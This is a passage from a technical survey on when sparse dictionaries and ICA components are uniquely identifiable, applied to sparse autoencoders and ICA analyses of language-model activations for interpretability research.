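for every z with at most a given number of non-zero entries. In other words, the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every sparse code. If this holds for all 2k-sparse vectors with δ below 1, then k-sparse codes are unique. Moreover, if two k-sparse codes each rebuild an observation to within an error e, their reconstructions differ by at most 2e, so the codes differ by at most 2e/√(1 − δ). The drawback is that checking the property means checking every possible combination of atoms, although a weaker version covers only the combinations that occur in the data.

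Without some condition like these, a stable dictionary does not imply stable codes. In their work on SAEs, Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms on a set of inputs with positive probability. Two researchers could therefore agree on every atom in such a dictionary but disagree about which features are present in a sentence.

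### Unique dictionaries

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, gave an early proof that sparse data can determine a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. Their theorem requires at least k + 1 examples of every possible set of k active atoms. It also requires any competing dictionary and its codes to meet the same conditions as the true ones, which is a significant restriction because a wrong dictionary need not meet them.

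Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed it. They assume that the true dictionary has a spark greater than 2k, but they require only that the rival have the same number of atoms and encode the data with k-sparse codes. Their proof makes the intersection argument rigorous. Let C be the number of possible active sets, and suppose the data contain k × C examples of each, in general position. The rival also has C possible active sets, so at least k of the examples from any one true set must share a rival set. Those k examples span the true subspace, so the rival's subspace must be the same. Once all the k-dimensional subspaces match, their intersections give matching subspaces of dimension k − 1, then k − 2, and eventually the lines containing the atoms.

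The theorem does not cover alternative dictionaries with more atoms than the original. For instance, a larger dictionary could keep every original atom, add d₁ + d₂, and encode some observations more sparsely.

The number of possible active sets grows very quickly with k, so both theorems require far more data than anyone could collect. With random examples, Hillar and Sommer's theorem needs only k + 1 per active set, but every set must still appear. Later theorems avoid this by assuming that the codes follow a particular random distribution. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, showed that for a square dictionary, with as many atoms as dimensions, the number of random examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms. The square case is easier because every alternative code is a linear mixture of the true codes, and mixing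 usually destroys sparsity, as it did with the two voices. Spielman and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that probably recovers the dictionary if the codes are sparse enough.

These results count non-zero entries, but that count is hard to optimise, so many practical methods instead minimise the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the code entries. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2010) proved that, for a square dictionary with low coherence and enough random examples, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum of this objective, meaning that no small change to the atoms reduces the sum. The theorem holds even when some observations are not sparse. In one illustration, they generated 1,000 points from two atoms in a plane, each active with probability 0.7, so both atoms were active in about half of the points. The ℓ1 objective still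 had minima only at the true atoms.

*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the ℓ1 objective but another dictionary achieves a lower value, so an algorithm that found the global minimum would return the wrong dictionary. Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* extends local identifiability results to some dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, again using a different objective.

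Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, obtained a global result by changing the objective. They limit the total absolute activity of each source to one and minimise the volume of the dictionary, |det D|. With enough random examples, every global minimum is the true dictionary, up to order, sign and scale. The dictionary must be square and invertible, but its coherence does not matter. For 110,000 examples and 768 atoms, each active 5% of the time with Gaussian strengths, their formula gives a probability of failure far below one in a trillion.

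Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extended this approach to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Their main theorem identifies the dictionary. To identify the codes as well, they need the further condition that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every sufficiently sparse code.

| Result | Size of dictionary | What the theorem establishes | Examples that suffice |
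|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | More atoms than dimensions | Unique among rivals that meet the same conditions | k + 1 for every active set |
| Hillar and Sommer | More atoms than dimensions | Unique among all k-sparse rivals of the same size | k + 1 random examples for every active set |
| Spielman and colleagues | Square | Unique for random sparse codes | Order m log m |
| Gribonval and Schnass | Square, low coherence | Local minimum of the ℓ1 objective | Order m log m |
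| Hu and Huang | Square | Only global minimum of a volume objective | Order m log m |
| Sun and Huang | More atoms than dimensions | Only global minimum of a combined objective | Order (m²/n) log(m²/n), if the active fraction is fixed |

### 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions

The smallest GPT-2 model has activations with 768 dimensions. If a dictionary for them has 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time, unique codes require a spark above 80. The maximum spark in 768 dimensions is 769, and random atoms reach it, so the condition can be met. With random atoms, codes would be unique for up to 384 active atoms.

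The coherence guarantee covers far fewer active atoms. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. Among the 8.4 million pairs of atoms, the largest cosine is typically about 5.3 standard deviations from zero, which gives a coherence of 0.19. The guarantee requires fewer than (1 + 1/0.19)/2, or 3.1, active atoms, so it covers three. If the coherence were 0.2, the limit would be fewer than 3, and the guarantee would cover only two.

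Choosing the atoms more carefully would not help enough. Bruckstein and colleagues give a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary, √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), which is 0.033 here. Even at that limit, the guarantee would cover only up to 15 active atoms. Covering 40 would require a coherence below 0.013, which is impossible for a dictionary of this size.

Trained dictionaries may be worse than random ones. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs with only positive codes often learn both an atom and its near-opposite. The absolute cosine between these two atoms is close to 1, so the coherence guarantee covers only codes with at most one active atom. The theorems above allow codes of either sign, so they don't use the positivity constraint, which distinguishes the two atoms.

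The coherence guarantee is weak because it must hold in the worst case. Suppose 40 atoms are active with strength 1, and we estimate the strength of one of them from its inner product with the observation. In the worst case, each of the other 39 overlaps with it by 0.19, the largest overlap between any two atoms in the dictionary, and all push the estimate in the same direction. The error is then 39 × 0.19, or 7.4. For a random active set, a typical overlap is 0.036, and the signs vary, so the overlaps partly cancel. The typical error is √39 × 0.036, or 0.23.

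Average-case results are therefore a better guide to what usually happens. Bruckstein and colleagues generated random sparse codes for a dictionary of 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. The dictionary's coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for a single active atom, but two standard algorithms recovered the correct codes with up to 26. Hillar and Sommer quote a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Suitable random dictionaries allow accurate recovery if n ≥ Ck log(m/k), where C is a constant. Recovering 26 active atoms in the experiment corresponds to a C of about 1.9. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, k log(m/k) is 185, so 768 dimensions would be enough for any C up to about 4. This suggests that 40 active atoms would usually be recoverable if the dictionary were random, but it extrapolates from a much smaller dictionary.

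That experiment used ℓ1 minimisation and a greedy search, which adds one atom at a time. A typical SAE has to choose all its active atoms in one step, which is harder. In the example with 40 active atoms of strength 1, the largest inner product with the input would typically be about 0.8 among the 4,056 inactive atoms, while the smallest among the active ones would be about 0.5. An encoder that chose the 40 atoms with the largest inner products would therefore make mistakes, even though the correct code is unique.

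Learning the dictionary takes much more data than finding codes for a known one. Hillar and Sommer's requirement of 41 examples for every active set comes to about 10⁹⁸ examples. Sun and Huang's (m²/n) log(m²/n) comes to about 220,000, but it omits a factor that depends on sparsity and is large when only 1% of atoms are active. Their explicit limit on the probability of failure becomes useful at about 1.1 billion examples, which is feasible because researchers already train SAEs on billions of tokens. But the theorem assumes that every active set is equally likely and that strengths are Gaussian, and neither assumption is plausible for language. It also applies only to exact minima of the objective, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one.

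### Applying the theorems to sparse autoencoders

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. Two SAEs have the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if their codes are exactly k-sparse, their reconstruction error is zero, their dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, and the data contain enough examples of every active set.

TopK guarantees the first condition, since it keeps at most k entries. For the spark condition, Song and colleagues rely on what they call the round-trip property, which is that encoding Dz returns z for every k-sparse z. Two different k-sparse codes then cannot produce the same activation, because the encoder would have to return both. They argue that training encourages this property. But the property must hold for every combination of k atoms, the vast majority of which never occur in the activations used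 for training. Real SAEs also have nonzero reconstruction error. Even if the theorem's conditions were met, training might not find the right dictionary. In a synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, where the spark condition almost certainly held, the atoms of an ordinary SAE had an average cosine of only 0.48 with the true ones.

The theorems also assume that a sparse code generated the data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that much of the literature starts from this assumption, and instead derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, including conditions on nested features. The assumption is strong because a finite collection of 40-dimensional subspaces has zero volume in a 768-dimensional space, so almost no vector has an exact 40-sparse code in a given dictionary. If one dictionary of 4,096 atoms gave exact codes for billions of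 activations, that would be very strong evidence for a sparse generator. SAEs give only approximate codes, and although some versions of the theorems tolerate noise, they still assume an exact sparse code beneath it. If a language model's activations have that structure, and the active sets are varied enough, the dictionary is unique among those of its size. Nobody has proved that activations have this structure, and if they don't, several dictionaries might fit them equally well.

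## Impossibility proofs for nonlinear mixing, and the reliance on linear representations

All the uniqueness theorems so far assume linear mixing. Suppose instead that x = f(s), where f can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; fuller version 1999) that infinitely many different sets of independent sources then fit the same data. This matters for neural networks because their activations depend on the input in a very nonlinear way.

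Some of this freedom is harmless. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and s₂, and a nonlinear f can undo the cube. At best, we can recover the sources up to their order and a separate invertible function of each, which replaces the freedom of scale in the linear case. But nonlinear mixing leaves far more freedom than this.

### Turning sources into Gaussians and rotating them

We start with two independent sources with any smooth distributions. We first stretch each one separately until its distribution is a standard Gaussian, so that a value at the 90th percentile of its source becomes 1.28, the 90th percentile of the Gaussian. We then rotate the two Gaussians, which leaves them independent. Finally, we undo the stretching by replacing each rotated value with the value at the same percentile of the original source.

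For example, suppose s₁ is at its 90th percentile and s₂ at its 50th. The stretched values are 1.28 and 0. The 45-degree rotation from the microphone example turns them into 0.91 and −0.91, so the new sources are at their 82nd and 18th percentiles. They have the same distributions as the old sources and are still independent, but each depends on both of the old ones. If a is the whole three-step map and t = a(s), then x = f(s) = f(a⁻¹(t)), so t fits the data exactly as well as s. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives this construction for any number of sources and any rotation. The rotation problem therefore returns, and non-Gaussianity cannot solve it this time because a nonlinear stretch can give a source's distribution any shape.

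Sparse sources block this construction. A source that is often exactly zero has a spike of probability there, and no smooth invertible function can make its distribution Gaussian. But sparsity does not make the sources identifiable. If we take only the moments when both sources are positive, and convert each value to its percentile among that source's positive values, the resulting points are spread evenly over a square. We can then rotate the points within a disc inside the square, by an angle that is largest at the centre and falls smoothly to zero at the edge. This preserves area, so the points are still evenly spread. After we convert the percentiles back to values, the sources have the same joint distribution as before and are zero at the same moments, but their values are mixed whenever the point falls in the disc.

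### Independent components in any data

An older construction by Darmois produces independent components from the data alone. Let y₁ be the percentile of x₁, and let y₂ be the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. Whatever x₁ is, y₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. In the room with two microphones, the first "source" would be a rescaled version of the first microphone's recording, which contains both voices. Starting with the second microphone would give different sources. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd because, if independence were enough, any observed variable could count as a source.

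As Gresele and colleagues point out, the construction works even if the original sources were not independent. Many datasets can't be separated into independent components under a linear model, but any data with a smooth density can be if the mixing is unrestricted. Finding independent components in that case is therefore no evidence that the data came from independent sources.

Locatello and colleagues brought the problem to disentanglement research in 2019 with *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement research tries to train networks to represent separate properties of an image, such as an object's colour and position, with separate variables. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any model with independent latent variables, there is a second model that generates the same data but mixes all of those variables together.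 Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, regard this as a slight variation on the earlier result. They also note that many popular models assume Gaussian latent variables, in which case rotating the variables is enough to produce the second model.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One remedy uses extra information about when or where each observation arose. Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first half of a recording, and the first source's variance rises to 4 in the second half while the other's stays at 1. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives signals whose covariance is 0 in the first half but −1.5 in the second. An alternative mixing function must give independent sources in both halves, so this rotation is ruled out.

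Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a general proof for data that fall into known segments. In each segment, the log-density of x is a sum of one term per source, plus a term for how much the mixing stretches volume near x. The volume term is the same in every segment, so subtracting one segment's log-density from another's removes it and leaves a weighted sum of fixed functions of the individual sources, such as their squares if only the variances change. Any other model that fits the data must give the same sums at every x. If there are more segments than dimensions, and the sources vary enough between them, the other model's functions must be linear mixtures of the true ones. Linear ICA can then separate them. In the simplest models, this recovers only the squares of the sources, so their signs remain unknown at every moment.

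Any observed variable, such as the country in an international study, can replace the segments if it changes the sources' distributions in a suitable way. Autocorrelation can also help, because the sources must then be independent of each other across time lags as well as at each moment. If document type were the variable for a language model with 768-dimensional activations, the proof would require at least 769 types, with the features independent within each. But features for bishops and for castling, for example, would probably still be correlated within documents about chess.

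A second remedy assumes that each observed variable depends on only a few sources. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, require that for every source, some set of observed variables has only that source in common. For instance, x₁ might depend on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₁ and s₃. Then x₁ and x₃ share only s₁, and the other two pairs isolate s₂ and s₃. The method fits the data with a function that has as few dependencies as possible. Under further technical conditions, this recovers the sources up to order and a separate invertible function of each. However, like the assumption of a sparse mixing matrix, this one makes sense only if the measured coordinates are meaningful, so it helps little with the residual stream.

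One can also restrict the mixing function f geometrically. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if x has as many dimensions as s and f is an isometry, meaning it preserves distances, then f must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, so this restriction is too strong to be interesting. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves identifiability under a weaker restriction, that f is a conformal map, which preserves angles but can stretch distances. Gresele and colleagues require only that small changes in different sources move the observation in perpendicular directions, and show that this excludes many of the known alternative solutions.

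Isometries are more useful when x has more dimensions than s. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube curves it in space without changing distances along the paper. Nelson and colleagues, in their work separating statistical from structural identifiability, give the example of a white square sliding across a black image. The image depends nonlinearly on the square's position, but equal small shifts always change the same number of pixels. If two analysts each flatten such a surface without stretching it, their coordinates can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. They can then use linear ICA to look for the axes.

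### Why dictionaries need linear features

An SAE rebuilds activations as a weighted sum of atoms, so it can recover the features only if the activations are such a sum. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) split the path from features to activations into a function g, which turns features z into data, and the network f, which turns the data into activations. The function g is nonlinear. For example, adding the pixels of an elephant photograph to those of a pink ball gives a blurred double exposure, not a clear picture of both objects. The linear theorems therefore apply only if the network undoes this nonlinearity, so that f(g(z)) is linear.

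Klindt and colleagues tested additivity on an image model. They added its activations for two pictures, each of a single object, and compared the sum with its activations for a picture of both objects. Over ten examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the activations for the combined picture than the activations for the two separate pictures were to each other. The same test on raw pixels found no significant effect. This is some evidence of additivity, but ten hand-picked pairs cannot show that it holds for most features.

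If a feature is not linear, a dictionary can still fit it but will divide it arbitrarily. Suppose a single source moves the activation along a quarter of a circle, from 0 to 90 degrees. Nine atoms spaced 10 degrees apart, from 5 to 85 degrees, would approximate every point using one active atom, with an error of at most sin 5°, or about 9%. Each atom would respond to a definite range of inputs and might look like a separate feature. But if the dictionary had ten evenly spaced atoms instead, none would be at the same angle as any of the original nine. Klindt and colleagues accept that properties such as an object's orientation may not fit a linear representation exactly.

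Purely additive features also cannot represent which properties belong together. In another of their examples, blue + triangle + red + square gives the same total whether the triangle is blue or red. To tell the difference, a network must either have features for combinations, such as "blue triangle", or represent the scene as something other than a sum of these four features.

### From identical predictions to a linear map

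For one layer, theory gives a reason to expect a linear relationship, although between two networks rather than between a network and the world. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) considers models whose last step is linear, which include most language models. Such a model gives token y after text x a probability proportional to exp(η(x)·t(y)), where η(x) is the final representation of the text and t(y) is a learned vector for the token.

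Suppose two models make exactly the same predictions. Subtracting the log probability of a reference token y₀ from that of y removes the normalising constant, so

η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀)) = η′(x)·(t′(y) − t′(y₀)),

where the primes mark the second model. If the representations have D dimensions, D suitable tokens give D independent linear equations. Solving them gives η(x) = Mη′(x), with the same matrix M for every text. Suitable tokens should be easy to find, since vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands. The proof resembles the one for segmented data, with tokens in place of segments.

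The matrix M can be any invertible matrix, so the theorem does not determine a set of axes within the final layer. It also applies only when the models' predictions are identical. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that two models' predictions can be very close, by the standard measure of distance between distributions, while their final representations differ substantially.

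Klindt and colleagues propose connecting theorems of this type to sparse coding in two steps. First, training makes the representation a linear function of the world's latent variables. Then sparse coding recovers those variables from the linear mixture. The first step requires a theorem about the world as well as the network, and they use one that Reizinger and colleagues proved for classifiers under specific assumptions about how the data arise. That theorem requires the representation to have as many dimensions as there are latent variables. Superposition violates this condition, so the theorem does not cover the case that requires an overcomplete dictionary. The theorem also places the latent variables on a sphere, where they are usually dense, while sparse coding needs them to be mostly zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

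*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) studies networks that learn by predicting their own representations of related observations. If the changing signal has Gaussian noise and the network reaches the best possible value of its objective, the signal is a linear function of the representation plus a constant, even when the observations also contain irrelevant variation. This result also requires the representation to have at least as many dimensions as the signal. In simulations with 20 signal dimensions, two versions of the training objective recovered almost all of the signal's variance, but two others recovered only 44% and 67%, so training may fall well short of the recovery that the theory guarantees at the optimum.

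### Inner layers, up to a rotation

SAEs often read from a network's middle layers, whose activations pass through many nonlinear steps before they affect the output. In March 2026, Nelson and colleagues proved a result for these layers by treating the network as an encoder f, which computes the inner representation, followed by a decoder g, which computes the output from it. They assume that g is smooth and maps different representations to different outputs, and that the set of representations is convex (it has no holes or dents). They also assume that g changes distances between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction (a *bi-Lipschitz* condition).

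Suppose two training runs produce the same outputs. We can pass from the first run's inner representation to the second's by applying the first decoder and then inverting the second. Each step distorts local distances by at most 1 + L, so together they distort them by at most (1 + L)². The combined map is therefore nearly an isometry, and a theorem from geometry places every near-isometry of this kind close to an exact one. The two inner representations must then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

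ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

This bound is very weak unless L is tiny. The formula for c gives about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three. In three dimensions, ε is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, so the bound is informative only if the decoder preserves distances to within about 0.14%. The constant does not shrink as dimensions are added, and language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Their later layers may also change distances, since two similar texts can have very different next tokens. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, but argue that common training techniques bring networks closer to satisfying it.

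They extend the theorem to language models using the result about the final layer. That result fixes the layer only up to an arbitrary linear map, so their argument seems to fix the inner layers up to an approximate linear map rather than a rotation. This makes little difference to the next step, because whitening reduces a linear ambiguity to a rotation.

Their second theorem covers ICA applied to each run's whitened representation. If the representations already agree up to a linear map with error ε, the ICA components agree up to a signed permutation, with error Kε + K′ε² for some constants K and K′. The theorem assumes that the ICA objective has a clear optimum, unique up to signed permutations, but it does not require the components to be truly independent. If the representation were Gaussian, every rotation would score equally well and the assumption would fail. The theorem shows that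 well-defined axes carry over from one run to another, but it does not prove that a network has such axes.

A third theorem gives conditions under which ICA on an autoencoder's inner representation approximately recovers the sources that produced the data. It assumes that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, that the function from sources to data and the autoencoder's decoder are both nearly isometric, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. It does not cover next-token predictors, because they do not reconstruct their input.

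### Testing the theory on trained networks

In their first experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and varied how nonlinear the networks were, with an entirely linear network at one extreme. The closer the decoder was to an isometry, the better the two representations agreed after rotation, as the theorem predicts. In this setting, reconstruction became worse as agreement improved.

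They then tested whether ICA could find known factors in four collections of images. Average modularity, which measures how close each learned variable comes to encoding a single true factor, rose from 0.39 for ordinary autoencoders to 0.65 after ICA. The best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. These are best-case figures, because the experimenters used the true factors to select the models.

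An experiment on microscope images of cells compared ICA axes with a control, a random rotation of the same whitened data. A classifier had to detect whether scientists had disrupted a particular gene, in batches of images it had not been trained on. It used decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so its performance depended on the choice of axes. For all six genes, the ICA axes gave better results than the random rotation, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement is small, but it must come from the axes, because both sets of coordinates contain the same information.

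Nelson and colleagues ran the most direct test of agreement between networks, using pairs of models trained separately on the same data. One pair were Pythia-160M language models, and others were masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. They measured the average distance between the two models' representations of the same input, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations. They first matched the models' original coordinates by reordering them and flipping signs, then found the best rotation and the best linear map. Finally, they ran ICA on each model separately and matched the resulting components.

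| Pair of models | Original coordinates, matched | Best rotation | Best linear map | ICA components, matched | Share of gap closed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

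The last column compares ICA with the best rotation, which is found using both models' representations. ICA uses only one model's representations at a time, so closing any of the gap suggests that the two models share some non-Gaussian directions. For Pythia, ICA closed 25% of the gap but reduced the error by only 8%, from 0.219 to 0.202. Because this is an average, it also cannot distinguish a slight improvement across all the axes from a close match on a few of them.

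Much of the difference between the two Pythia training runs was not linear, a problem that comes before the choice of axes. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues implies that if two models make identical predictions, some linear map between their representations reduces the error to zero. Real training runs do not make identical predictions. The best linear map between the Pythia runs left an error of 0.131, or 60% of the error from matching the original coordinates, even though Nelson and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same data. The Pythia representations came from the layer just before the output, so they do not test the theorem about inner layers of language models.

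These results are not strong evidence against larger dictionaries, because ICA can return at most one component per dimension, or 768 for Pythia-160M. If the model represents several thousand sparse features in superposition, no set of 768 axes could match them all. ICA might then find different approximations in the two models even if their underlying features were the same.

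## Measurements of activations: random directions look Gaussian and some directions do not

Projecting activations onto a direction gives one number per token, and we can measure the shape of the distribution of these numbers. If a network has sparse features, this distribution should be far from Gaussian along a feature's direction and nearly Gaussian along a random one. Researchers can look for this contrast in a model without knowing its features in advance.

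### Why most directions look Gaussian

Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. The reason is mostly geometric. The projection of a fixed vector x in d dimensions onto a random direction has a nearly Gaussian distribution with variance ‖x‖²/d. If a second vector is nearly perpendicular to x, its projection onto the same direction is nearly independent of the first. So if we project a million vectors of equal length onto one random direction, and almost all pairs of them are nearly perpendicular, the results look like a million independent draws from one Gaussian.

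Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed that these conditions on length and angle are necessary as well as sufficient. If the lengths vary, most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, as in the shared-volume example. Its excess kurtosis is three times the variance of the squared length, divided by the square of the mean squared length.

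In one of their examples, which is very sparse, each of d coordinates takes a fixed value with probability λ/d and is otherwise zero, so λ coordinates are active on average. The number of active coordinates varies between vectors, and for large d the formula gives an excess kurtosis of 3/λ along a typical random direction. With 768 coordinates and an average of 40 active, the excess kurtosis is only 0.075 along such a direction, compared with about 14 along each original coordinate. Dümbgen and Zerial therefore warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look normal.

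### How far a feature should stand out

If a feature is present at a fixed strength on a fraction p of tokens and absent on the rest, its excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, or about 95 for a feature active on 1% of tokens. An equal mixture of 1,000 such features, if they are independent, has an excess kurtosis of 95/1,000, or 0.095. A random mixture weights the features unequally, which raises this to roughly 0.28. By this measure, the single feature is more than 300 times further from Gaussian than either mixture.

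Superposition weakens this contrast because other features interfere. If 4,096 independent features of this kind have random directions in 768 dimensions, the projection onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of the other 4,095. Together they contribute about 5.3 times as much variance as the feature, which lowers the excess kurtosis from 95 to about 2.4. But a random direction has an excess kurtosis of only 0.07, so the feature's direction should still be easy to tell from a random one with a large sample.

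### Searching for the exceptions

Around 1970, Joseph Kruskal proposed looking for unusual projections of data, long before anyone applied the idea to language models. In 1974, Jerome Friedman and John Tukey suggested searching for the projections whose histograms showed the most clustering. *Projection Pursuit* (Huber, 1985) surveys the field that grew from this work. Later methods often scored a projection by its distance from a Gaussian, since almost any direction would give a Gaussian histogram.

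One such score is *negentropy*, the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance as the projection, minus the entropy of the projection. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so negentropy is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else. Negentropy also connects projection pursuit to ICA. The mutual information between components, which measures their dependence, equals the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Rotating whitened data does not change the joint entropy, so the rotation that makes the components least dependent also has the largest total negentropy.

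Calculating entropy requires the whole density, which is hard to estimate. FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999, uses a simpler measure that compares the average of some function G of the projection with its average for a Gaussian. A common choice is G(y) = log cosh y, which grows only about as fast as |y|. If the projection is scaled to unit variance, a value of 20 has a fourth power of 160,000 but a log cosh of only about 19, so outliers affect this measure much less than they affect kurtosis.

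The algorithm has five steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the data and whiten them, giving vectors z.
2. Choose a random unit vector w.
3. Replace w with the average of z·g(wᵀz) minus w times the average of g′(wᵀz), where g is the derivative of G (the hyperbolic tangent, if G is log cosh).
4. Rescale w to unit length.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until w stops changing, apart from its sign.

FastICA finds several components either one at a time, keeping each perpendicular to those already found, or all together, making them perpendicular to each other after every round of updates.

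The update is easiest to understand with G(y) = y⁴/4, which makes it a search based on kurtosis. If the data are a mixture of independent sources, the projection is a weighted sum of the sources, and step 3 changes each weight qᵢ to κᵢqᵢ³, where κᵢ is the source's excess kurtosis. For two sources with equal kurtosis and starting weights of 0.8 and 0.6, cubing and rescaling gives 0.92 and 0.39, then 0.997 and 0.075, then 1.000 and 0.0004, so after three rounds the direction has almost completely isolated one source.

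### ICA on three language models

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira applied ICA to word embeddings in *Discovering universal geometry in embeddings with ICA* (2023). In *ICA Lens* (2026), Liu and Han argue that researchers have paid too little attention to ICA for language-model activations, partly because standard implementations often fail on them. They fitted ICA to one million residual-stream activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and to each model's token embeddings.

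Fitting was difficult because some tokens have extremely long activation vectors and a few components keep oscillating after the rest have settled. Liu and Han divided every activation vector by its length. They also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had settled, and marked the remaining components as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Before these changes, 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers converged. Dividing by length raised this to 8, and the 95% rule raised it to 10 before any halving.

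Normalising also makes the results easier to interpret, because it removes the variation in length that can make every direction heavy-tailed. But it departs from ICA's linear model, because dividing by the length of the whole vector makes each feature's measured strength depend on which other features are present. Features that were independent before will be slightly dependent afterwards.

#### Kurtosis

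Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of ICA components, the atoms of publicly released SAEs, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, the random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE atoms were clearly less Gaussian, and the ICA components were the least Gaussian. ICA components should be less Gaussian than random directions, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not trained to maximise kurtosis, although training for sparsity does favour heavy tails.

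Individual components have large excess kurtosis. Liu and Han list 50 randomly sampled components from each model, and the median for the GPT-2 sample is about 23. An on-off feature without interference would have this excess kurtosis if it were active on about 3.5% of tokens. The highest value in the GPT-2 sample is 298, for a component that responds to the word "after".

These measurements are good evidence that the activations are spread unequally across directions, whereas they would be spread equally if the vectors differed only in length. The measurements do not show that the components are independent, which the uniqueness theorem requires.

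#### Human labels

Annotators tried to describe each of the 150 sampled components, using its strongest examples and prompts written to test their descriptions. They gave 142 components a usable label and were highly confident about 127. The "after" component scored −22.7 on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", but only 1.5 on "through" when it replaced "after". The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

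Interpretability also appears linked to kurtosis in the sampled components. Only one of the ten with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. However, Liu and Han do not report labelling random directions or SAE atoms in the same way, so the audit does not establish how much of the success is due to ICA. The second expert also saw the original labels, which makes agreement more likely.

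A search for high kurtosis probably favours simple features. For each component, Liu and Han measured the shortest stretch of text, ending at the current token, that was enough to reproduce its response, up to a limit of 11 tokens. This stretch tended to be shorter for components with higher kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component for one word is active rarely and strongly, while a component for a subject or a style of writing may be moderately active across many tokens. A network could use both kinds, but the single-word component is easier to find by searching for non-Gaussian directions.

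#### Probing and intervention

Liu and Han then used two tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, selects the few coordinates that best separate texts about a given concept from other texts, and trains a linear classifier on only those coordinates. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs, even though the SAEs had far more features to choose from. It also consistently beat principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. A full set of principal components contains essentially all the information available to ICA, so ICA's advantage over PCA must come mainly from its choice of axes.

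The other test removes the coordinates most associated with one class of text and checks whether this hurts a classifier for that class more than classifiers for the other classes. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of coordinates. With larger numbers, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings, but both results suggest that the ICA axes are useful for more than describing the shape of the data.

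#### Overlap with SAE features

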